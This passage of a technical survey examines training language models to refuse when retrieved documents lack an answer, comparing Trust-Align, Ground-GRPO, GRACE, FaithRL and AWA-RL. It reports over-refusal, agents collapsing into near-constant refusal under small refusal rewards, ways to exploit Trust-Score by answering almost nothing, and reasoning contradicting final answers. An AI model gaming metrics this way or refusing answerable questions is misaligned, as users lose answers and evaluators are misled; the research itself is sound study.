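On ASQA, GPT-4 scores 61.85, 62.96 and 84.35 on the three parts, for an average of 69.72. A system that refuses every question gets a total of 8.76 on ASQA and 13.78 on QAMPARI, since only its refusal score is above 0. A system that answers every question gets 13.05 points on ASQA and 7.59 on QAMPARI from the refusal score, and the rest of its total depends on the quality of its answers.

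Equal weights let a system offset a ten-point loss in citation F1 with a ten-point gain on refusals. Whether that is appropriate depends on the use. A reader who checks every citation may prefer better citations, while one who rarely checks may benefit more from reliable refusals. The decision to answer or refuse has more than a third of the weight in practice, because it also affects $F1_{AC}$ through $F1_{\text{ans}}$.

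Better refusals alone can raise Trust-Score considerably. Suppose a system answers every ASQA question, gives 70% of the available claims when a question is answerable, and has a citation F1 of 70. Its Trust-Score is 54.7. Now suppose it learns to refuse exactly the 338 unanswerable questions and its other answers stay the same. If its citations were equally good on answerable and unanswerable questions, citation F1 stays at 70. The refusal score rises to 100 and the correctness score to 70, so Trust-Score rises to 80.0. The system has improved, but none of the 25-point gain comes from better citations.

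The overall Trust-Score can rise even when citation F1 falls. On ELI5, Phi3.5-mini trained with FRONT, a method for improving citations, answered 96.6% of the questions, with a citation F1 of 61.41 and a Trust-Score of 34.74. The version that Song and colleagues trained to refuse answered 24.9%, with a lower citation F1 of 47.42 but a higher Trust-Score of 46.14.

A system can also exploit the fact that citation F1 covers only answered questions. If it answered one answerable question perfectly and refused the rest, its citation F1 would be 100, and its Trust-Score would be 42.3 on ASQA, 47.5 on QAMPARI and 48.6 on ELI5. GPT-4, with the prompt that asks for refusals, scored 40.35 on QAMPARI and 49.33 on ELI5, so a system that answers one question in a thousand would beat GPT-4 on QAMPARI and nearly match it on ELI5.

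LLaMA-3-8b came close to this strategy on ASQA without any training. Under the default prompt, it answered about 850 questions, with a citation F1 of 61.59 and a Trust-Score of 58.50. Under the prompt that asks for refusals, it answered only about 14, which lowered its Trust-Score to 39.36. The citations in those 14 answers contributed 28.8 of the 39.36 points.

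## Training refusals with preferred and rejected answers

Asking for refusals in the prompt made LLaMA-3-8b refuse nearly every ASQA question. Song and colleagues' alternative, Trust-Align, trains a model on about 19,000 questions, each paired with a set of documents, a preferred response and a rejected response. The preferred response is a refusal if the documents do not contain the answer.

### Learning from good and bad responses

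The simpler way to train on such data is supervised fine-tuning, which uses only the preferred responses and makes them more probable. Let $x$ be the prompt (instruction, documents and question), $y_w$ the preferred response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces the response $y$. Training minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right],
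$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. The model never sees an example of what to avoid.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed a method of the same name (DPO) that also uses the rejected response, $y_l$. It starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward function $r(x,y)$ rates each response, and training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

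$$
\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).
$$

The reference is normally a copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model $\pi^*$ that solves this problem satisfies

$$
r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).
$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which is too expensive to compute, but DPO does not need it. Under the Bradley–Terry model of choices, people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both responses have the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Let $g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference model. Making the observed preferences as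 probable as possible then means minimising

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\right].
$$

The loss compares how much more probable each response has become since training began. It is small when the preferred response's probability has grown much more than the rejected one's. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler and more stable because it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

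Before training changes either probability, the loss for each pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Song and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41. The pair's weight in the next update also falls, from 1/2 to 1/3, so the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence.

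The loss depends only on how the preferred response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. It would also be 0.41 if the preferred response became half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable. DPO can therefore lower the loss just by making rejected responses less probable.

### From 10,000 questions to 70,000 document sets

Song and colleagues took 3,000 seed questions from the training set of ASQA, 3,000 from that of QAMPARI and 4,000 from that of ELI5. They grouped similar questions together and used the language model Mixtral-8x7B to rate from 1 to 7 how much each group needed outside information. They gave priority to groups rated 4 or higher.

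For each question, they retrieved 100 documents and used TRUE to check which reference claims each document supported. They then picked five documents that covered as many of the expected answers as all 100 did. They also recombined documents to produce several versions of the same question, each with support for different claims.

Song and colleagues made questions unanswerable by choosing documents that resembled the supporting ones but supported none of the claims. For the question about American independence, a passage about Fourth of July parades might qualify. A model cannot identify these unanswerable questions by topic alone. They also shuffled the documents so that the model could not learn to cite documents based on their position. The process produced 69,503 combinations of a question and a document set.

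### Assembling the pairs

The preferred response to an answerable question contains only claims that the documents support. For ASQA and ELI5, GPT-4 turned these claims into fluent text and put a numbered label after each claim. A program then replaced the labels with citations, looking for the smallest set of documents that covered the claims in each sentence. QAMPARI's answers are already lists, so they needed no rewriting. For unanswerable questions, the preferred response is the fixed apology.

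The rejected responses are mistakes that a model actually made. Song and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7b on the seed questions and ran it on all 69,503 combinations. It made at least one detected error in 40,985 cases and none in the other 28,518. The researchers sorted the errors into five types.

| Error | What the model did | Responses | Severity $e_i$ | Weight $w_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Refused an answerable question | 8,786 | 1 | 0.50 |
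| Over-responsiveness | Answered an unanswerable question | 13,067 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Inaccurate answer | Left out claims that the documents support | 14,783 | 1 − correctness | 0.40 |
| Overcitation | Added redundant citations | 12,656 | 1 − citation precision | 0.34 |
| Improper citation | Cited documents that do not support the sentence | 9,592 | 1 − citation recall | 0.26 |

The severity of a response is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i e_i$. The last three weights match each error type's share of all errors of those three types, so they reflect how common an error is, not how much harm it does. A redundant citation can therefore count for more than an unsupported sentence, which is hard to justify.

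Song and colleagues kept the most severe half of the errors on answerable questions and the most severe half on unanswerable ones, which left about 19,000 pairs. It appears from the counts that over-responsiveness did not overlap with the other error types. If so, every answer to an unanswerable question had a severity of 0.50, and the ranking could not order these answers by severity. About a third of the pairs would then train the model to refuse. In others, the rejected response is an over-refusal, so they train the model to answer.

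Keeping more pairs did not help. When trained on only the top quarter, LLaMA-3-8b had a higher Trust-Score on QAMPARI (57.73 against 54.95) and ELI5 (47.55 against 44.87), and almost the same score on ASQA.

### An answerable pair and an unanswerable one

Suppose the documents for the independence question support two expected answers. Document 1 dates the declaration to July 2, 1776, and document 3 dates the Treaty of Paris to September 3, 1783. The preferred response states each date in its own sentence and cites the document that gives it.

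The fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7b might instead give only the 1776 date and cite document 1 along with document 4, which is about parades. This response omits half of the supported answers, which adds 0.5 × 0.40 to its severity. One of its two citations is useless, which adds 0.5 × 0.34. Document 1 supports the sentence, so there is no penalty for improper citation. The total is 0.37, compared with 0.50 for an over-refusal.

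The unanswerable pair uses the question of where Barack Obama was born, adapted from Song and colleagues' slides. In this example, the documents give only his date of birth, his mother's age at his birth and his move to Indonesia at six. The preferred response is the apology. The rejected response is that he was born in Hawaii on August 4, 1961, with a citation to the document that gives the date.

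The rejected response is true, but "Hawaii" comes from the model's memory rather than the documents. DPO makes this response less probable relative to the apology, so the model learns to follow the documents-only rule even when that means withholding a correct answer.

### The gain over FRONT

Song and colleagues compare Trust-Align mainly with FRONT. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed FRONT to improve citations and describe it in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*. A FRONT model first copies supporting quotes from the documents and then writes an answer based on them. It is trained on about 8,000 search queries with answers by ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues removed answers that ChatGPT rated as uninformative, which presumably removed nearly all refusals. FRONT also has a DPO stage, but its rejected responses are weak answers from a smaller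 model, and none of its pairs teach the model when to refuse.

On ASQA, LLaMA-3-8b had a Trust-Score of 69.23 after training with Trust-Align and 56.67 after training with FRONT. Trust-Score is the average of three parts, so each part contributes a third of its own change to the gain.

| Test set | Answered: FRONT / Trust-Align | Trust-Score: FRONT / Trust-Align | From refusal decisions | From citations | From answer correctness |
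|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 99.1% / 56.4% | 56.67 / 69.23 | +8.0 | +7.4 | −2.8 |
| QAMPARI | 100% / 22.4% | 18.91 / 54.95 | +16.0 | +12.8 | +7.3 |
| ELI5 | 99.5% / 15.5% | 27.18 / 44.87 | +15.2 | +1.9 | +0.6 |

Refusal decisions contribute the most to the gain on every test set and account for 86% of it on ELI5. FRONT is easy to beat on refusals because it almost never refuses. Its refusal score on ASQA is 41.62, below the roughly 50 that a model could get by refusing at random. The Trust-Align model's score of 65.49 reflects some real skill, but the model also over-refuses often. It refused 219 of the 338 unanswerable questions and 194 of the 610 answerable ones, so almost half of its refusals were wrong.

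TRUE's role makes the refusal gain less certain. It was used to label which training questions were answerable, and it helped label the test questions too, so a model could score well by learning TRUE's mistakes. With test labels from text search alone, the Trust-Align model's refusal score on ASQA is 57.60. FRONT's would be between about 45 and 50, based on its nine refusals. Refusal decisions would then contribute 2.6 to 4.3 points instead of 8.0.

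The citation scores are calculated on different sets of questions. FRONT's 66.14 on ASQA comes from 939 answers, while the Trust-Align model's 88.26 comes from 535. The 7.4 points may therefore reflect better citations, easier questions or both. Separating the two would require experiments that remove the refusal data.

FRONT had two other disadvantages. Trust-Align's training questions came from the same three datasets as the tests, while FRONT's came from elsewhere. Song and colleagues ran the baselines at a temperature of 0.5 and their own models at 0.1, and a lower temperature makes word choice less random. With LLaMA-2-7b, their version of FRONT had a citation F1 of 68.86 on ASQA, compared with 73.59 in the original paper by Huang and colleagues. A shortfall of that size would lower Trust-Score by about 1.6 points, so it could explain only a small part of the gain.

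Trust-Align beat every baseline in 26 of 27 comparisons across nine models and three test sets. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7b on ELI5, where FRONT scored 46.34 and Trust-Align 45.04. All nine models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of these gains is weak evidence of how much the strongest models of late 2026 would improve.

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised the Trust-Score of GPT-4o, a larger model, from 65.88 to 72.09 on ASQA, from 33.69 to 56.99 on QAMPARI and from 41.58 to 48.99 on ELI5.

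### DPO against supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, without DPO, accounted for 9.8 of the 12.6 points LLaMA-3-8b gained over FRONT on ASQA, bringing its score to 66.45. Its refusal score was 66.06 without DPO and 65.49 with it, so the rejected responses did not make the model better at choosing when to refuse.

Training on preferred and rejected answers with DPO mainly affected the citations. It raised citation F1 on ASQA from 80.95 to 88.26, but the share of questions answered fell from 69.0% to 56.4%, so the gain could come from refusing more often. Other models improved while refusing less. In 9 of the 27 comparisons, the DPO model answered more questions than the supervised one, and its citation F1 was higher in all nine, by 0.6 to 8.6 points. LLaMA-3.2-3b, for example, went from 75.63 to 84.21 on ASQA while answering 77.9% of the questions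 instead of 68.0%. More frequent refusals cannot explain these nine gains, although the two models may not have answered the same questions.

DPO also improved FRONT's citations. With LLaMA-2-7B on ASQA, citation F1 rose from 67.44 after the first, supervised stage to 73.59 after the DPO stage. Huang and colleagues found that citation quality gradually fell as they increased $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5. Song and colleagues used 0.5, so a lower value might have given them better citations, although their training data are different.

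DPO had the higher Trust-Score in 26 of the 27 comparisons, though often by only a point or two. Differences that small are unreliable for a single model. For example, Song and colleagues report two scores for the DPO-trained LLaMA-3-8b on ELI5, 44.87 and 46.88, though the share of questions answered is the same in both. The consistency across models is therefore better evidence than any one result.

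DPO also did better than SimPO, a related method that doesn't use a reference model. LLaMA-3-8b scored 66.94 on ASQA with SimPO, barely above its score with supervised fine-tuning.

### Why answer correctness fell on ASQA

On ASQA, only two of the nine models had a higher correctness score after Trust-Align than with their best baseline. Song and colleagues attribute this to over-refusals, which lower the recall component of the score, $R_{AC}$. LLaMA-3-8b refused 194 answerable questions, while FRONT refused only one.

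They also argue that the answers themselves became more complete, because the precision half, $P_{AC}$, usually rose. For LLaMA-3.2-3b, it was 54.63 after Trust-Align and 52.94 after FRONT. But $P_{AC}$ also rises when a model stops answering unanswerable questions.

Counting only the answerable questions that each model answered removes this effect and reverses the result. LLaMA-3.2-3b gave 74.2% of the available claims after Trust-Align and 79.4% after FRONT. LLaMA-3-8b gave 74.2% after Trust-Align, on 416 questions, and 79.2% after FRONT, on 609. Over-refusal therefore explains only a little more than half of LLaMA-3-8b's 8.3-point drop in correctness, and less complete answers explain the rest.

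The training data may have caused some of these omissions. When TRUE fails to detect that a document supports a claim, the pipeline leaves the claim out of the preferred response, which trains the model to omit it. ELI5 has a similar problem because its three reference claims can miss part of the original answer. For a question about why burns blister, the claims leave out that blisters protect the skin underneath. Song and colleagues suspect that such gaps are one reason their models trailed GPT-4 on ELI5.

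Users lose more answers with Trust-Align than the correctness score suggests. Across all 948 ASQA questions, LLaMA-3-8b's responses contained 41.8% of the expected short answers after training with FRONT and 23.5% after Trust-Align. Part of this loss is intended, since Trust-Align discourages answers from memory, but the over-refusals and omissions are not.

On QAMPARI, correctness rose for all nine models. About 70% of its questions are unanswerable, so a model gains more precision by refusing. LLaMA-3-8b's answers also became more complete, containing 62% of the available claims on the 147 answerable questions it answered, compared with 30% for FRONT on all 295. Huang and colleagues attribute FRONT's low recall on QAMPARI to the list format, which differs from FRONT's training data. Trust-Align's training data included 3,000 QAMPARI questions, so this improvement probably comes more from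 practice with lists than from learning when to refuse.

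## Training refusals with rewards

Trust-Align uses preferred and rejected responses chosen before training begins. Reinforcement learning does not require either kind of response in advance. The model answers each training question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The score has to account for everything the researchers want, including when the model should refuse. Small changes to the scoring have produced some models that answer every question and others that refuse almost all of them.

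### Group relative policy optimization

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares a model's answers to one question with each other. The model writes a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$ to question $q$, and each answer earns a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is the distance from the group's average reward, measured in standard deviations:

$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.
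$$

Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable. In the form that Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) use in *Abstain-R1*, training maximises

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),
$$

where $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function removes any gain from pushing that ratio above $1+\epsilon$ for a good answer, which keeps each update small. The last term is the same penalty for drifting from a reference model that DPO starts from.

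GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same question. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. A model that never produces a refusal during training therefore can't learn to refuse, however large the reward for refusing.

### Scoring an answer under Ground-GRPO

Ground-GRPO, the method in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, comes from some of the researchers behind Trust-Align and uses questions from the same training data. The model trains in two stages, first on 300 answerable questions and then on 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. It writes eight responses to each question.

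| Reward | Amount |
|---|---|
| Markers | The share of the four required markers, which open and close the reasoning and the answer, that appear exactly once |
| Format | 1 if the layout is correct |
| Correctness | 0.5 for each statement that contains an expected answer |
| Citation | 0.5 if such a statement has a correct citation, −0.5 if its citation is wrong |
| Refusal, answerable question | 0.5 for not refusing |
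| Refusal, unanswerable question | 0.85 to 1 for a response close to the stock apology, otherwise 0 |

The refusal rewards apply only in the second stage. A response with the wrong layout receives only the first reward, and an answer to an unanswerable question receives no reward for its content.

For the question about American independence, suppose document 1 supports the 1776 date, document 3 supports the 1783 date and document 4 is about parades. A response gives both dates but cites document 4 for the second. It earns 2 for its markers and format, 0.5 for not refusing and 1 for the first date with its citation. The second date earns 0.5 and its citation loses 0.5, so the total is 3.5. The table compares this response with three others, as if these four were the whole group. The totals add the rewards for separate statements, although the published equations don't specify whether to add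 or average them.

| Response | Markers and format | Not refusing | First date | Second date | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dates, both citations correct | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.43 |
| Both dates, second citation wrong | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Two wrong dates | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | −0.65 |
| Refusal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | −1.17 |

A correct date with a wrong citation earns no more reward than omitting the date. But the whole response scores above average, so training makes all of it more probable, including the citation to the parades. The reward also doesn't depend on the citations of any statement that lacks an expected answer. A made-up detail in a third sentence would not lower this reward, but it would lower ALCE's citation recall.

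The rewards also determine how sure a model should be before it answers. Let $p$ be the probability that the documents contain the answer, and $c$ the correctness and citation reward the model can expect if they do. Answering then earns $p(0.5 + c)$ on average and refusing earns about $1 - p$, so answering pays if

$$
p > \frac{1}{1.5 + c}.
$$

A model that expects to give one correct, well-cited statement should answer if it is more than 40% sure. With two such statements, the threshold drops to 29%. The reward therefore favours answering, especially when the model expects to give several such statements.

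### One model learned to refuse and three did not

Ground-GRPO worked well for Qwen3-8b with reasoning turned off. On ASQA, the refusal score rose from 41.97 to 66.67 and citation F1 from 74.74 to 87.97. The untrained model answered nearly all of the 948 questions and the trained model answered 671, so the two citation scores cover different sets of questions. The published scores imply that the trained model refused 169 of the 338 unanswerable questions and 108 of the 610 answerable ones.

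The other three models answered almost every question after the same training. Each cell below gives the share of questions answered, the refusal score and citation F1 on the answered questions.

| Model, without reasoning | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 70.8% / 66.67 / 87.97 | 52.5% / 67.96 / 49.98 | 34.2% / 64.22 / 73.71 |
| Qwen3-4b | 99.6% / 40.42 / 74.91 | 99.8% / 23.10 / 21.15 | 98.2% / 19.63 / 31.52 |
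| LLaMA-3.1-8b | 100% / 39.15 / 77.02 | 100% / 22.78 / 20.20 | 100% / 17.15 / 40.47 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 100% / 39.15 / 80.19 | 100% / 22.78 / 22.21 | 100% / 17.15 / 48.35 |

LLaMA-3.1 changed the most. Before training, it answered only 1% to 4% of the questions. Afterwards it refused none, so its refusal scores are the same as those of a system that answers every question. The first stage probably caused this change. It contains no unanswerable questions, so every refusal scores lower than any correct, well-cited answer in its group. If the model has stopped refusing by the time the second stage begins, all eight of its responses to an unanswerable question receive the same refusal reward, which gives GRPO no signal in favor of refusing.

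This explanation fits the results for a LLaMA-3.1 model that had first learned from Trust-Align's preferred responses and already refused 28% of the ASQA questions before Ground-GRPO was applied. That model kept refusing, and its refusal score ended at 65.24. Qwen3-8b's results are harder to explain, because it also answered nearly everything at the start. It may have produced just enough refusals for training to reinforce them.

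The penalty for wrong citations also affected refusals. When the researchers removed it, both Qwen3 models answered close to 100% of the questions, and Qwen3-8b's refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 67.96 to 22.78. One possible reason, based on the threshold above, is that a badly cited answer then earns 0.5 instead of 0, so answering has a higher expected reward and the model needs less evidence to answer.

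Training also made some answers less complete. Qwen3-4b's correctness score on ASQA fell from 62.50 to 51.25, although it answered almost every question before and after training. On QAMPARI, Qwen3-4b ended with a correctness score of 0.46 and LLaMA-3.1 with 0.93. Both models answered all or nearly all of the questions but got almost none of the items right.

Supervised fine-tuning on Trust-Align's data usually gave better results than Ground-GRPO, though it used about 27,000 examples against Ground-GRPO's 3,300. For Qwen3-8b, fine-tuning alone reached a Trust-Score of 60.82 on QAMPARI, against 43.95 for Ground-GRPO. On ELI5, Ground-GRPO scored higher, with 54.74 against 42.95. Combining the two methods worked much better when fine-tuning came first.

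### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers compared three such models with versions that answer directly, on ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. With prompting alone, the reasoning version had the higher Trust-Score in eight of nine comparisons. Ground-GRPO then added 11.5 points on average to the reasoning models and 7.0 to the others. (The two training stages together usually did better than either alone.)

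Most of the reasoning models' advantage came from refusals. Their refusal scores were higher than those of the direct-answer models by an average of 13.1 points before training and 20.4 after it. The gap after training is partly due to two of the three direct-answer models in this comparison, which stopped refusing altogether. Qwen3-8b did learn to refuse without reasoning, and it later scored higher on ExpertQA without reasoning (60.92) than with it (52.55).

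The Qwen3 models give the cleanest comparison because the same weights can run with or without reasoning. LLaMA's reasoning version is a separate model that DeepSeek trained on outputs from its R1 model, so any difference could come from that training.

The final answer did not always follow from the written reasoning. When asked who has scored the most goals in world football, one trained model identified Josef Bican, with 805 goals, in its reasoning, but its final response was an apology for not finding an answer. To discourage this, the researchers added a reward for reasoning that entails the final decision. Agreement between reasoning and decision rose by 8% on average, but Trust-Score fell slightly in five of six cases.

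### Paying for the answer only after the right decision

The standard results for Ground-GRPO include citation F1. The results for the other methods in this section include no scores for inline citations, although some of those methods reward the use of evidence.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, make the model declare its decision first. Its response must begin either with a block of sentences copied from the documents or with a block stating that the evidence is insufficient. An answer follows in both cases. The reward then has gates:

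$$
R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{wrong format} \\ 0.5 & \text{right format, wrong decision} \\ 1.5 & \text{evidence correctly declared insufficient} \\ 1.5 + \alpha E + \beta A & \text{evidence correctly used.} \end{cases}
$$

$E$ and $A$ measure how closely the copied evidence and the answer match the reference versions. Both use Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If the model wrongly declares the evidence insufficient, the reward is only 0.5 even for a perfect answer. If the evidence is insufficient, a correct answer from memory adds nothing to the reward. The model may still give such an answer as long as it warns that the evidence is insufficient, so GRACE trains the model to add a disclaimer rather than to refuse outright.

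The training data come from five retrieval methods, including a perfect one and a random one, so that the misleading passages range from obviously irrelevant to very similar. A program ensures that the supporting passages are present in half the examples and replaces them with distractors in the other half. The training algorithm is DAPO, a relative of GRPO that uses the same group-based advantage.

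Training improved Qwen3-4B, but by much less than the rise in exact matches that Zhao and colleagues emphasise. On HotpotQA, exact matches with the reference answer rose from 17.57% to 65.20%, mostly because the model changed its wording. A language model judged the untrained model's answers correct for 89.53% of the 296 answerable questions, and the trained model's for 91.55%. The trained model also flagged 66.18% of the 204 unanswerable questions, up from 60.78%. On QASPER, which contains questions about research papers, the share of unanswerable questions flagged rose from 42.23% to 74.90%, but correct answers to answerable questions fell from 78.83% to 74.25%.

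In an ablation on HotpotQA, the full method's copied sentences had a Rouge-L overlap of 70.36 with the annotated evidence on the answerable questions. When the researchers gave credit only for exact matches, the overlap fell to 21.82, but overall accuracy fell only from 81.20% to 80.40%. A model can thus learn when to answer without learning to quote the right evidence. A sentence outside the annotated evidence may support the answer equally well, but such sentences alone are unlikely to explain so large a drop in overlap.

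### Removing all the evidence or only part of it

To make a question unanswerable, GRACE removes every annotated supporting passage, while *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes exactly one. The questions in *FaithRL* need several documents, so the rest of the evidence stays in place. In the *Parasite* example, the model might still receive the passage that names the director but not the one with his birth year. Matching keywords between the question and the documents therefore no longer reveals whether the answer is there.

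*FaithRL* sets its rewards according to how good the model was before training. If $x_0$ is the share of questions it got right and $y_0$ the share it answered wrongly, the reward is

$$
R = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{correct answer or correct refusal} \\ 0 & \text{refusal of an answerable question} \\ -x_0 & \text{any other answer.} \end{cases}
$$

When a question is certain to be answerable, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the model's chance of being right exceeds $x_0/(x_0+y_0)$. For the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, which got 54.1% right and 32.8% wrong on MuSiQue, this threshold is 62%. It rises to 78% for Qwen2.5-7B, which made fewer errors.

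In the hand-scored example, a bad citation was rewarded because it appeared in a good response. To address this, a separate verifier checks whether each reasoning step uses the required evidence. If a response is above average, training reinforces only the steps that pass, and if it is below average, training penalises only the steps that fail.

Averaged over three test sets, Llama-3.1-8B responded correctly to 84.3% of the questions after this training and hallucinated on 9.8%. With plain GRPO, it responded correctly to 80.7% and hallucinated on 16.1%. Correct refusals count as correct responses, so these numbers do not show separately how well the model handled questions it should answer and questions it should refuse.

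For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of supported reasoning steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. Plain GRPO also rewards correct refusals, but it produced no meaningful increase. As in the GRACE ablation, the use of evidence improved when it was rewarded directly. The verifier that set the rewards probably also produced this measurement, so some of the rise may come from steps that satisfy the verifier without being supported. The check also does not establish causal faithfulness.

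Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, show what can go wrong when training removes all the support. Their method, RBA, uses supervised learning instead of rewards. Each question appears with three contexts: $C^+$ has the supporting documents, $C^{\pm}$ adds misleading ones, and $C^0$ has only the misleading ones. If $\ell(a \mid C)$ is the negative log-probability of response $a$ given context $C$, training minimises

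$$
\ell(\text{answer} \mid C^+) + \ell(\text{answer} \mid C^{\pm}) + 0.5\,\ell(\text{refusal} \mid C^0).
$$

The middle term teaches the model not to refuse merely because documents conflict. Adding the last term reduced the share of test questions with missing support that Qwen3-8B answered from 100% to 0%, while its accuracy on supported questions stayed at 66.13%.

The refusal examples needed documents relevant to their questions. When the documents came from unrelated questions, the model still answered 66.58% of the unsupported cases. On TriviaQA, where it can often answer from memory, it answered 99.22%. It had learned to refuse when the documents were off topic, which is much easier than noticing that relevant documents lack the answer.

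RBA's success did not extend to partial evidence. When one supporting document remained but the rest of the chain was missing, the model answered 83.07% of the time instead of refusing. *FaithRL* trains on such cases, and its models hallucinated on 7% to 10% of all questions, answerable and unanswerable together. This suggests that the harder training examples help, but only tentatively, because the studies used different models and test questions. RBA's answers are short strings without citations, scored only on whether they match the reference.

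### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

A bare refusal leaves the reader to work out what to search for next. Liang and colleagues therefore give their model, Abstain-R1, a larger reward for a refusal that identifies what is missing or wrong in the question. One of their examples asks for $x^2 + y$ but never defines $y$. The model receives 0.3 for replying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining that $y$ is undefined. A small language model compares the explanation with a reference. The questions are unanswerable because they lack information or rest on a false premise, not necessarily because a search failed. The study doesn't measure citations.

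On answerable questions, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1. The penalty for refusing prevents the model from refusing too freely. Without it, the model refused 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of the answerable ones. With it, the figures were 68.1% and 20.4%. The drawback is that a guess on an answerable question always earns more than a refusal.

Abstain-R1 has 3 billion parameters and starts from Qwen2.5-3B, which refused 9.4% of the unanswerable questions and almost never gave a correct explanation. After training, the model refused and gave a correct explanation on 55.1% of these questions, compared with 46.5% for the far larger DeepSeek-R1.

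The reward for explanations accounts for little of this, since the rate was still 50.2% without it. Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples before the reinforcement learning mattered far more. When Liang and colleagues skipped that step, the model still refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but explained only 8.5% correctly. GRPO has little to reinforce when a model rarely produces a good explanation.

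### Collapse into constant refusal

A reward for refusing can also make a model refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (July 2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained a search agent that can query Wikipedia up to 20 times before it responds. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount for a refusal. With no reward for refusing, Qwen2.5-7B answered 49.3% of the questions correctly and refused 1.7%. With a reward of 0.05, it refused 99.9% and answered none correctly.

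Constant refusal is a poor strategy even by the reward's own standard, since it earns 0.05 per question when answering could earn about 0.49. Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing is much easier than carrying out a search in several steps, so an agent drifts towards it. GRPO's formula suggests a further cause. Suppose that 15 of 16 responses are wrong and one is a refusal with reward $r$. The mean is $r/16$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{15}\,r/16$, so the refusal's advantage is

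$$
\frac{r - r/16}{\sqrt{15}\,r/16} = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.9.
$$

When a refusal is the only one of 16 attempts to earn a reward, the size of the reward cancels out. A refusal worth 0.05 is reinforced as strongly as one worth 0.5, or as a lone correct answer would be. One correct answer among the other 15 attempts would put the 0.05 refusal below average, but an agent that has not yet learned to search probably produces many groups without a correct answer. Each time refusing is reinforced, the agent makes fewer attempts that could turn out correct.

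The collapse did not occur when the agent first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. That agent refused 23.9% of questions with a refusal reward of 0.20, and only 44.1% even with a reward of 0.80. The starting point also mattered when the researchers made 30% of the training questions unanswerable instead of rewarding refusals. The agent trained from scratch then refused 52.2% of the test questions, while the one that had first learned from the stronger model refused 1.8%.

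Their remedy, AWA-RL, gives each question its own refusal reward. They first train an agent without refusals and estimate $p$, its success rate on each question. The base reward for refusing is then

$$
R_{\text{base}} = 1 - \max(p, 0.05)^{\gamma}.
$$

The reward for refusing is higher on questions that the agent usually gets wrong. The exponent $\gamma$, which Zhang and colleagues call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1, and lower values encourage the agent to try answering. If the agent succeeds a quarter of the time, the reward for refusing is 0.75 with $\gamma = 1$ but 0.24 with $\gamma = 0.2$.

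A second adjustment compares the refusal rate in each training batch with the rate that the success estimates imply. The reward for refusing rises if the agent refuses too rarely and falls if it refuses too often, and it would reach −1 if the agent refused everything. The adjustment follows a running average and moves in steps, so that random variation between batches does not keep changing the target.

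With $\gamma = 0.2$, the agent trained from scratch refused 24.6% of the questions instead of nearly all of them. The prepared agent did better still:

| Prepared agent | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for refusing | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
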